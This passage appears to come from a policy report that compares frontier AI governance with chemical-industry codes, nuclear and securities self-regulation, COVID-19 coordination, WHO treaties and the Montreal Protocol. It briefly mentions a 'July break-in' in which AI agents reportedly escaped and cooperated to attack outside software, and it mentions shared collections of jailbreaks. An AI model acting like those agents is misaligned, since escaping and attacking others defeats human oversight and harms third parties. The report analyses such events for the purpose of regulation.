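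King and Lenox tested these views on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories report their emissions each year. First they weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then, for each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit:

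E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²,

where s is the facility's size, measured by its number of employees. A facility that emits more than E* is dirtier than its peers.

Members were larger and better known than other companies, and they polluted more than others of their size and branch. They then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox are cautious about the slower improvement because it lost statistical significance when they allowed for permanent differences between companies. That test provides only weak evidence, since it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither test shows a benefit from membership.

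The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but the rate of improvement rose after 1990 only among non-members. Members continued at about their old pace. An association that reported only the total could easily present it as the achievement of its code. King and Lenox suggest that the code may still have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

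### Less safe for the neighbours, safer for the workers

Because companies choose whether to join the code, any comparison of members with non-members is doubtful. If the companies that find pollution hardest to cut join to get advice, the code will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for a factor that would make a company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying.

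An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the idea with the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, complying with the code will cost the company less, so Dow is more likely to join. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. This doesn't work for companies with only one plant, so to include them, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other predictors of membership, such as whether a company had belonged to the association before the code existed.

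Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, while pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. The size of that increase is uncertain. The draft, which covered fewer plants, found increases of only 7–9% in pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the test. The method would also fail if Dow applied in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey. Still, like King and Lenox, they found no sign that the code reduced pollution.

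The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. After the BP oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended that the drilling industry copy Responsible Care, although nobody had tested whether the code prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) tested this in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, using data on 2,963 plants and counting accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

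This time they needed a reason for joining that was unrelated to accidents. Federal law required plants to install strict controls on certain hazardous air pollutants. A company that emitted mainly those pollutants had to reduce them anyway, so following the code's pollution rules cost it little extra, and it could join for the publicity. But the controls, which burn or absorb gases before they leave a plant, shouldn't affect whether a worker falls or a tank explodes.

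By this method, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. For this estimate to be right, members would have had about 4.3 without the code, nearly four times the rate at non-members. That may be true if the most dangerous plants joined, but the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model and was significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members' plants with similar plants outside the code, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or roughly 30%.

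Even the smaller figure is a benefit, yet the same code did not reduce pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to what a company gains from each kind of improvement. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and a plant may be able to prevent many of them if its managers are more attentive. Cutting pollution often takes expensive equipment, and a company may gain nothing from it if the law doesn't restrict the chemical. This fits the baggage model, in which firms voluntarily adopt only the controls that pay for themselves.

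### What outside certification added

King and Lenox suspected that the code lacked informed outsiders who could check members and punish them. In 2005 the association added the checking by making third-party certification compulsory. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with other plants before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either, in a sample of 1,136 facilities.

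These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they give little reason to hope that audits alone will make a voluntary code work. A likely explanation is that the certifiers checked a company's management system, and a company can have all the required procedures and still pollute as much as before, much as firm C could comply with sham monitoring. Certification also gave nobody outside the association the power to fine a member or close its plant.

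### Laws that require a plan

During the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to examine how they used toxic chemicals and to draw up plans for using less, but let each factory choose its own goals and methods. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, call this management-based regulation. It falls between a voluntary code and a conventional pollution limit. It is the closest of these cases to a framework with delegated details, although it delegates more, because each factory also decides how much to achieve.

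Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without laws requiring them to plan. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to cut waste at its source. Coglianese and Nash, who heard the results at a conference before publication, reported that the reduction was nearly 60,000 pounds greater than at comparable plants. This figure measures weight, so a pound of a mild chemical counts as much as a pound of arsenic.

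Factories did not choose whether these laws applied to them, so the comparison is more convincing than one between companies that joined a voluntary group and companies that did not. But states that pass such laws may differ from other states in other ways, such as how strictly they enforce their existing rules.

Having to write a plan can lead a company to do more. Coglianese and Nash explain that looking for savings costs money, so a company may never discover that it could save money by using less of a solvent. Once the law makes it look, it has every reason to act on what it finds. By the same logic, a planning law does little about measures that cost a company more than they save, and its effect may fade as companies run out of cheap improvements. Many participants at the conference thought the largest improvements would still require strict standards or specific technologies.

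Voluntary planning has a weaker record. In 1998, the Environmental Protection Agency and the metal-finishing industry set up a programme with ambitious goals, and about 300 companies joined. Members reported large improvements since 1992, but a study that Coglianese and Nash describe found that many of them had happened before the programme began.

Company reports can also mislead regulators about what a law has achieved. Under the Massachusetts planning law, factories had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, say that up to 40% of the apparent fall in the state's toxic releases may come from factories dropping below that threshold and no longer having to report.

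### Reactor operators and the regulator behind them

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, though unlike the Bhopal disaster, the accident killed no one. Public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to the Live Science opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. In December 1979, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

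INPO sends teams of its own staff and employees of other operators to inspect each plant. It grades the plants, and executives learn how theirs compares. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums, so a poor inspection can cost an operator money even if the public never hears of it. These incentives are stronger than Responsible Care's, and they are backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant.

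The company that ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania ignored INPO. An INPO evaluation in December 1984 found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The plant kept running for more than two years, until the NRC ordered both of its working reactors to shut down on March 31, 1987. The group says operators had been sleeping on duty, playing video games and having rubber-band fights.

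After the shutdown, INPO's president, Zack Pate, called the Peach Bottom plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, according to the group's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*. In September, the NRC's chairman told executives of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, that they would not be restarting it soon, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported. When INPO visited in October, it found that the company had still done little to hold its senior managers accountable.

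The NRC let the plant restart in 1989. By then the company had retrained its control room operators and replaced their high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the episode cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine. The fine was the largest in the NRC's history, but keeping the plant shut cost far more.

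INPO was good at finding the problem but could not make the company fix it. King and Lenox say that INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which could then inspect for itself, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown order. An industry body that can go to a regulator can privately threaten to do so, and it doesn't have to punish a member itself.

The NRC enforced safety inconsistently. The law allowed it to close a dangerous plant, but in the 1980s it had no guidelines for deciding when to do so and left some plants running despite similar problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* describes how security officers at Peach Bottom were later found to have slept on duty, again with managers' knowledge, and the NRC responded in 2008 with almost no penalty. A company can't predict whether such a regulator will catch it or spare it.

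Rees gives the main account of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and considers it a surprising success. His book draws on well over 100 interviews, so it is a good source on how INPO put pressure on operators but a weaker one on how much safer their plants became as a result. The industry's record did improve. American reactors produced a little over half of their possible output in 1980 and nearly nine-tenths in 2000, and none has had an accident like Three Mile Island since.

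Neither fact shows how much INPO contributed. Output measures reliability, which is only loosely related to safety, and serious accidents were rare before 1979 too. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, and operators improved their equipment and training. Researchers have no similar reactors outside INPO to compare with its members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where nearly every company joins at the same time. Responsible Care is easier to judge because most chemical companies did not join.

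### A club that brokers can't leave

Chemical companies could also benefit from Responsible Care without joining it. In separate work on trade associations, Nash observes that nonmembers can enjoy many benefits of an association's work, such as its lobbying. American securities law prevents this among brokers by requiring nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private body.

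FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as how brokers treat customers and keep records. It submits them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, which asks for public comments and generally has to approve a rule before it takes effect. FINRA then inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. Members can appeal penalties to the SEC.

Compulsory membership removes the reason firm C had for leaving its agreement. A broker that left FINRA would lose its business with the public, and members know that their competitors have similar duties. The law also gives FINRA its disciplinary role, so it can impose penalties that a chemical association would hesitate to use for fear of breaking antitrust law.

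An obvious weakness of the arrangement is that the regulated firms pay their regulator. Critics have raised this point about FINRA, which the head of Google DeepMind proposed as the model for an AI standards body in July 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rate their bonds, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to address the problem by having more public representatives than industry ones on its board. The article reports a lingering worry that the public representatives' own conflicts of interest can shift the board's priorities over time.

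FINRA is better evidence that compulsory self-regulation is workable than that it makes brokers honest. As with INPO, almost every firm in the industry is a member, so researchers can't easily find similar non-members for comparison.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Regulators and researchers in these industries could count things like the pounds of a named substance a chemical plant emitted or the trades and money in a broker's records. King and Lenox could rank thousands of factories only because federal law required the factories to report their emissions, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers produce nothing as easy to count. The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that there is no settled science for assessing the most advanced models, and that a certificate may mean little for a system that keeps changing.

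Reactors are also hard to hide. In the late 1980s, the NRC had at least one inspector assigned to each of the 107 operating plants, and an inspector who found an operator asleep could easily recognise the problem. The warning signs at OpenAI before the July break-in were harder to interpret, even for the company's own leaders. An outside inspector of AI would need both access to the place where a warning sign appears and enough expertise to recognise it.

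These difficulties seem to favor planning laws. Stavins and Miller report a model in which such laws are most likely to be cheaper than other regulation when companies differ a lot, the risk is hard to measure, regulators would need a lot of information to write detailed rules, and the size of the danger is uncertain. Frontier AI meets all four conditions. But when a risk is hard to measure, a useless plan is also hard to spot. Bennear's results come from toxic releases, which factories produce routinely and have to report. Serious AI incidents are more like chemical accidents, for which the evidence comes from a voluntary code and is much less certain.

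It is also doubtful whether AI developers share a common fate. In the Live Science article, a management scholar argues that a disaster at one developer would discredit them all, as a disaster at one reactor would have discredited all reactor operators. The reaction to the July break-in gives this some support, since observers questioned the whole industry's testing practices. But chemical companies also shared a bad reputation, and Responsible Care still did not reduce their pollution. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by changing public opinion of the industry instead of the industry's conduct.

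Reactor operators also competed with each other less than AI developers do. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, list differences that may explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care: it involved fewer companies, regulation reduced the competition between them, and the NRC served as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Frontier AI has few companies, but they compete fiercely for the same customers. A reactor operator lost little business by showing another how to run a control room, but an AI developer that explains a failure may help a rival catch up. A developer may even gain customers from a rival's accident, as long as the public blames the company and not the technology.

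## The record of states facing epidemics and other cross-border risks

Governments often have no higher authority over them, unlike the hazardous industries, which all had a government with power over them, even if it didn't always use it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, each government had to decide whether to close shops and schools and keep people at home. Its own residents bore the burden, while part of the benefit went to places the virus would otherwise have reached. The pandemic is therefore a large real-world test of how governments handle a burdensome control against a spreading risk.

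### What one state's lockdown did for others

American states issued stay-at-home orders on different dates in spring 2020, which let researchers separate the effect of a state's own order from the effect of other states' orders. In *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020) combined movement data from more than 22 million phones in 2,502 counties with data on which counties people usually visited and where their Facebook friends lived.

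A county's own order appeared to reduce the number of places people visited by 6% when the analysis left out what other places were doing. When it included orders in counties linked to that county by residents' travel, the estimated effect of the county's own order fell to 4%, and orders in half of those linked counties reduced visits by another 2.3%. The estimated influence of other places was much larger when the analysis accounted for friendships. Orders in all other states reduced visits by 13%, and orders in just 36% of the states with close ties to a state reduced visits there as much as the state's own order.

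These figures indicate how tempting it was to free-ride. If the effects are additive, a state that issued no order while all the others did still got almost three-quarters of the reduction in movement it would have had by joining them. *Quantifying the spatial spillover effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on pandemic risk* similarly concludes that a region with loose rules can have a much flatter epidemic because its neighbours have strict ones.

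Some of the influence probably came from imitation. Holtz and colleagues studied changes in movement caused by things other than policy, such as bad weather. When people in one place went out less, their friends elsewhere did too. But the estimated response was nearly twice as large as the change that caused it, so the exact figure is hard to believe.

The study also measured movement rather than infections, and it did not adjust for local hospital admissions or deaths, which may have led both to the orders and to more caution among residents. *Interdependent program evaluation* (Zhao, Holtz and Aral, 2021), a follow-up, adjusted for cases, deaths and unemployment and found a similar pattern. A state's own reopening raised movement by 2–3%, while reopening by all the other states raised it by 12–21%. When a county reopened while a nearby one was still under a stay-at-home order, travel from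 the closed county to the open one rose by 12–16%. Residents of a state that kept its restrictions could therefore catch the virus in a neighboring state and carry it back.

Holtz and colleagues then used a simple model to estimate the loss from acting separately. Each state has a target for reducing movement and wants to meet it with as few restrictions as possible. Suppose two states want reductions of 10% and 8%, and each loses the square of any shortfall plus 1 for each point of restriction. Without spillovers, they impose restrictions of 9.5 and 7.5 points. If half the effect of each state's restrictions carries over to the other, they impose about 7.7 and 3.7. The state with the slightly lower target now restricts less than half as much as the other, although both achieve the same reductions as before.

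Holtz and colleagues estimate that a lack of coordination could make the states up to 69% worse off, by the model's measure, when spillovers are as large as those in the phone data. That is the extreme case, and the model shows little gain from coordination when restrictions impose little burden or spillovers are small.

### Leaving lockdown together

In April 2020, most European countries were in lockdown and had to decide when to end it. *Assessing the impact of coordinated COVID-19 exit strategies across Europe* (Ruktanonchai, Floyd et al., 2020) used phone data from Google and Vodafone to simulate what would happen if one country ended its lockdown early.

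If France had ended its lockdown on April 15 and all other countries had waited four more weeks, a second epidemic would have reached a quarter of Europe's population 35 days earlier than if all countries had ended their lockdowns together. An early exit by Germany would have mainly endangered its neighbours at first, while one by France would have led to outbreaks in large cities across the continent. Early exits by small or poorly connected countries would have made little difference.

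Ruktanonchai and colleagues also simulated countries locking down several times. In one version, all the countries locked down at the same time. In the other, half of them, chosen at random, were in lockdown at any moment. With four three-week lockdowns, the virus stopped spreading within Europe in 90% of the simulations when the countries acted together and in 5% when they did not.

Every country spent the same number of weeks in lockdown in both versions, so timing alone produced the difference. A country that is going to close anyway usually gains by closing when its neighbours do. This resembles the two-firm example at a price of 95, where a believable announcement may be enough. It also suggests that agreement among a few well-connected countries could achieve a lot even if the others did not join.

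The gap of 90% to 5% is probably too large to expect in practice. The simulation had no infected travellers arriving from outside Europe, and its countries lifted their lockdowns on schedule even if cases were still high. It also ignored that travellers tend to go home after a short visit, so the virus spread more easily in the simulation than it would in reality. Real countries also had reasons to disagree about lockdown dates, because the epidemic reached them at different times.

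### Germany's emergency brake

In spring 2021, Germany tried a negotiated agreement on restrictions and then a binding law with the same threshold. The 16 states were responsible for most restrictions, and their leaders met regularly with Chancellor Angela Merkel to agree on common ones. Nobody could enforce these agreements against a state that ignored them.

On March 3, 2021, Germany's federal and state leaders agreed to relax restrictions gradually, with an "emergency brake". Stricter rules would return wherever the weekly number of new cases stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row. Cases soon rose above that level in much of the country, but several states avoided using the brake. Brandenburg at first set its own threshold at 200. North Rhine-Westphalia allowed districts above 100 to keep shops open to customers with a negative test.

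On March 23, the leaders agreed on a near-total shutdown over Easter as well. Merkel withdrew it the next day because there was no time to work out the practical details, and she apologised. The federal government then introduced a bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zum Schutz der Bevölkerung* (2021), to control infections uniformly across the country. The new brake came into force on April 23 and expired on June 30, according to a note by the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag (2021), the federal parliament.

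The law applied district by district, and states could always be stricter.

| Weekly cases per 100,000 people in a district | What federal law required | What the states decided |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | No restrictions under the brake | Their own restrictions |
| Above 100 for three days | A household could meet one other person; a night curfew; limits on shops; schools taught half of each class at a time | Any stricter rules |
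| Above 165 for three days | Schools also stopped teaching in person | Exceptions for final-year classes; emergency childcare |

The law was only partly a framework that delegated the details. In districts above the threshold of 100, it prescribed the methods as well as the goal, so a district that had found another way to reduce infections still had to impose the curfew. The rule was the same everywhere, but the restrictions applied only where local case numbers were high enough.

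Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´*, compared case numbers before and after the law took effect. Cases grew exponentially in late March. From March 29 to April 24, varied state rules slowed the growth by about 50%, or by about 75% in regions with stronger limits on contacts. Between April 24 and May 14, cases fell in every state at similar rates. Schuppert and colleagues conclude that the stricter national measures caused the fall, and that the earlier local measures could slow the spread but not stop it on their own.

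Hamburg was the exception. It had imposed hard restrictions, including a curfew, three weeks before the federal law, and the law made no significant difference to its trend. This suggests that the restrictions mattered more than who ordered them. If so, the law helped mainly by extending strict rules to states that hadn't chosen them.

The evidence is still weak, because the law took effect across the whole country at once, leaving no similar region for comparison. The law also had no direct effect in districts below 100. Schleswig-Holstein had few districts above that level, yet cases fell there too. Falling infections in neighbouring states may have helped, and other factors unrelated to the law may have too.

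Several other things were changing at the same time:

- Growth had begun to slow about three weeks before the law, around the Easter school holidays, when people also changed their behaviour. Gaps in testing and reporting over Easter make the size of that slowdown uncertain.
- Vaccination was progressing quickly among people over 60. Schuppert and colleagues point out that cases also fell sharply between the ages of 15 and 59, where they think vaccines had little effect so early.
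- Rapid tests before activities were a new measure in March and April, according to Nagel and Mueller (2021). They could find infections that people would otherwise have passed on.
- A more contagious variant, B.1.1.7, had been taking over. Lehr (2021), who led a modelling group at Saarland University, estimated its share at 78% in mid-March and expected about 90% by early April. This helps to explain the rapid growth in March but not the fall in May.
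- Warmer weather might also have helped, but April and May were both unusually cold and wet.

The evidence that the March agreement failed is stronger than the evidence that the April law succeeded. States that had accepted a threshold of 100 ignored or weakened it when it became hard to keep to, and other states could not stop them. But the higher body was also slow to act, and the national infection rate more than doubled in the seven weeks between the agreement and the law.

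### Separate states and a union that could only advise

The United States federal government could have coordinated more than it did. In April 2020, the White House published reopening guidelines whose criteria included two weeks of falling cases or a falling share of positive tests. Governors were free to ignore the guidelines, and many reopened before their states met the criteria.

Some states coordinated with their neighbours, as in the Northeast, but the phone data suggest that such regional groups were too narrow. New York's order affected movement in Florida more than any other state's order did, although the two states are more than 1,000 kilometres apart. Holtz and colleagues recommend that federal bodies coordinate policy even where local governments make the final decisions.

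Pacces and Weimer (2020), in *From Diversity to Coordination*, explain that the European Union's treaties leave health policy to the member countries. An EU agency assesses the danger of a disease for all of them, and each government decides how to respond. The EU can help governments exchange information and recommend measures, but it can't order or forbid a lockdown.

In spring 2020, COVID-19 rules differed between EU countries. Belgium had stricter rules than the Netherlands, so Belgians bore some of the risk that the Dutch had chosen for themselves. Countries closed their borders in response, which interrupted the movement of workers and goods that the EU is meant to protect. In October 2020, the governments agreed on a common map that coloured regions green, orange or red according to their infection figures. Each government still decided whether travellers from a red region had to take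 a test or go into quarantine.

The EU was able to do more with a binding rule on a narrower subject. From July 2021, every member had to issue and accept vaccination and test certificates in a common format, though each government could still restrict travel. Such a rule is probably easier to adopt than a common lockdown, because every country gained tourists and workers from it and none had to close businesses.

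### The case for deciding locally

Pacces and Weimer also give good reasons for leaving decisions to individual governments. A national government knows its own hospitals and has some idea of how its citizens will react to an order. Societies disagree about how much risk to accept. Voters can also punish their own government for a bad decision more easily than they can punish the EU.

American data support the claim about local conditions. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 shelter-in-place orders varied by state* (Feyman, Bor and colleagues, 2020) found that stay-at-home orders reduced movement by 12 percentage points on average, but the effect ranged from a fall of 35 points in one state to a rise of 11 in another. Orders tended to work better in richer and more densely populated states. A single national order could therefore have placed a heavy burden on people in some places for little benefit.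 Some of the variation between states may be due to noise or other events in the same weeks, since a stay-at-home order is unlikely to have made people go out more.

Differences between states' rules also let researchers compare their effects. Schuppert and colleagues could link strict contact limits to slower growth only because some German states had them and others didn't. The federal brake ended that variation and some deliberate experiments. The city of Tübingen, for example, had been keeping shops and theatres open for people who had tested negative that day, and had to stop when the law took effect.

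But governments learned from each other too slowly for this to help much early in the pandemic. Pacces and Weimer observe that politicians watched hospitals fill up in other countries and still waited to act until their own were in danger. They blame the way epidemics grow. In the early weeks, voters see few sick people and businesses complain loudly about the cost of restrictions. By the time the danger is obvious, it is too late to compare policies.

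They argue that waiting made no economic sense even for a country that cared only about itself. They cite an estimate that Italy's measures prevented up to 80,000 deaths in a month. Economists value each life at about $5 million, based on how much Italians would pay to reduce their risk of death, so the benefit was up to $400 billion, or 20% of the country's annual output. The death figure is an early estimate from a model, and putting a price on lives is controversial. But even if the benefit were much smaller, it would be hard to explain the delay by free-riding alone.

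In 2020, many governments apparently delayed a control whose benefits would have outweighed its drawbacks, because they didn't act on warnings from elsewhere. Penalties for free-riding would not directly correct that mistake. A rule that sets the trigger in advance, as the German brake did, might help more, because officials would no longer have to persuade the public while the danger is still hard to see.

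### A duty to warn without penalties

The World Health Organization (WHO) can't order a country to contain an outbreak. Its main treaty on the subject, the International Health Regulations of 2005, deals largely with warning others. A government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious outbreak and another 24 hours to notify WHO if it could become an international emergency. Officials answer four questions:

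1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

The International Health Regulations require states to notify WHO of a health event that meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious public health impact, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require a report. WHO can also follow up news reports and ask a government to confirm them, but it can't inspect without the government's permission, and the treaty contains no penalty for failing to report.

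The first warning of COVID-19 came partly through this second route. On December 31, 2019, WHO staff noticed a public statement by health officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan about a cluster of pneumonia cases. They asked China for information the next day and received it on January 3. Doctors in Wuhan had been seeing such patients for weeks. Whether China broke the rules depends on when its officials knew enough for the 48-hour limit to begin, and outsiders still can't establish that with confidence. The July break-in raised a similar question about OpenAI.

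Compliance was also poor after WHO declared an international emergency on January 30, 2020. An independent panel later concluded that too many governments spent February waiting to see what would happen. Many countries closed their borders against WHO's advice, and some didn't send the explanation the treaty requires for such measures.

A government that promptly reports an outbreak may suffer for it. In November 2021, South Africa quickly reported Omicron, a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, and within days dozens of countries had banned travel from southern Africa. Such bans can encourage governments to conceal outbreaks, just as fines for AI incidents can encourage developers to conceal them.

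In 2024, WHO's members amended the treaty to add a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency", require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the treaty, and create a committee to help countries comply. The amendments still contain no penalties, and countries could reject them. The United States rejected the amendments and has since left WHO, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to WHO.

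### The missing part of the Pandemic Agreement

In May 2025, WHO's members adopted a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, but postponed the hardest part, the rules for sharing virus samples and the products developed from them. Laboratories need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus quickly to develop tests and vaccines. The countries where outbreaks begin fear that they will hand over this material and then be among the last to receive the products. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 for this reason.

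The WHO Pandemic Agreement provides for a system called pathogen access and benefit-sharing. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, some of it free. An annex is supposed to explain how this would work, and WHO (2025) announced that it was due at the World Health Assembly in May 2026. On May 1, 2026, WHO (2026) reported that member states needed more time, and three weeks later the Assembly gave them another year.

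The ninth round of talks ended on November 13, 2026, without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports what negotiators called "significant progress" and plans for three more rounds between January and March 2027. WHO members have promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). No country can sign the Agreement until members adopt the annex, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. Sixty countries must then ratify the Agreement before it takes effect.

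The main dispute is over who gives up control first. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a proposal by African countries to keep samples and data in the countries or regions that collected them. A manufacturer would get access only after accepting their terms and signing a contract with WHO to share the benefits. Some negotiators reply that companies may be able to get the sequences anyway. Pakistan, speaking for its region, answered that countries will share quickly only when they can see what they get in return.

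The European Union has proposed a different model. According to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), both proposals include a network of laboratories and legally binding contracts, but they differ over where to keep the material, when others may pass it on, and when a company starts to owe something in return.

The parties also disagree about how much detail to leave for later. Some want complete standard contracts in the annex, while others want it to set minimum requirements and let WHO negotiate with each manufacturer. More than 80 countries, many of them African, submitted draft contracts in December 2025. Countries that expect to have little influence over those negotiations see flexibility as a way for manufacturers to avoid their obligations.

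This complicates the case for a framework that leaves details to the parties. If they all have to agree on the same details, leaving those details for later saves little time because it only postpones the argument. WHO's members could adopt the Pandemic Agreement in 2025 partly because they had not settled what they would owe one another.

The delay also fits Fearon's argument that parties bargain hardest over terms they expect to last. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of WHO, seemed to have this problem in mind in November when he told negotiators that they didn't need "a perfect system for all time" and could strengthen the system later. But countries that gain from the first version might not agree to change it, so the others have reason to hold out now.

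### Trade limits on countries that stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that almost every country can join a treaty without a world government to enforce it. It restricted chemicals, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. A country that kept producing CFCs would still have benefited from other countries' cuts, and could have sold CFCs to members whose factories had stopped making them.

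The treaty removed much of that opportunity. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it and, later, stop exporting CFCs to them. They also had to restrict imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators. An outsider that already met the treaty's limits could get an exemption. As more countries joined, an outsider had fewer trading partners, so staying out became more expensive. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

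A trade ban is a more believable threat than the one A and B could make in the three-firm example, because members can carry it out without giving up their own protection. The ban can also benefit their producers by keeping out a competitor.

Factors other than the trade measures also contributed to the treaty's success. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and a fund set up in 1990 paid their extra costs of doing so. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was developing substitutes. For the United States, the expected reduction in skin cancer was worth far more than the cost of giving up CFCs, so it had reason to act even if others did not.

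The ban also depended on customs officers being able to recognise the banned goods. They can test the gas in a cylinder or look up the coolant in a refrigerator. The treaty's members considered also restricting goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as some electronics. They decided this was impractical because an inspector could not tell how a factory had made them.

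## What AI developers have agreed among themselves

AI developers have agreed on very little compared with the members of the Montreal Protocol. They have promised to share warnings, give outside evaluators access and be able to shut down their own models, but they have not promised to stop work when a rival has an incident.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it asks of them | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
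|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Six American companies | Voluntary sharing of warnings | No outside check announced | None announced |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Access for outside assessors | The assessors, as far as their access allows | None beyond bad publicity |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine companies and nine governments on the official list | Shutdown mechanisms, disclosure, some outside testing | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | None in the text |
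| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Common standards for tests and incident reports | Certified outside auditors | No powers described |

### Sharing warnings

When AI companies launched the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, they wanted a safe way to exchange information about risks. Their experts and lawyers later spent about a year working out what competitors could tell one another. Under the resulting agreement, described in the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, only members receive the information. The agreement covers flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). It also covers attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to act autonomously.

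The July break-in fits these categories poorly. The agreement defines threats as attacks on AI models, but in July AI models attacked somebody else. The weakness in Artifactory was a flaw in ordinary software. The agents' ability to escape and work together would probably have counted as a dangerous capability if OpenAI's leaders had recognised it in time. The companies that OpenAI did warn, JFrog and Hugging Face, were not among the six members that the Forum's director listed for Congress in June (Meserole, 2026).

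Members seem to use the agreement. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that they had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. The Forum gave no figures and named no incident that the exchange had prevented, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped. Armbruster's *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that relies on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a more specific example, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its answers. The three companies were worried about Chinese competitors.

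A developer loses business when somebody copies its model, so it has a selfish reason to help detect copying. Warning other developers about a jailbreak takes little effort, and the sender can expect useful warnings in return. The baggage model predicts that voluntary agreements will work in these cases. It gives less reason to expect warnings that embarrass the sender, and the agreement does not oblige a member to send any.

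Keeping warnings inside the Forum gives other developers a reason to join, but leaves them less protected until they do. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with frontier developers that are not members.

### Evaluators with badges and laptops

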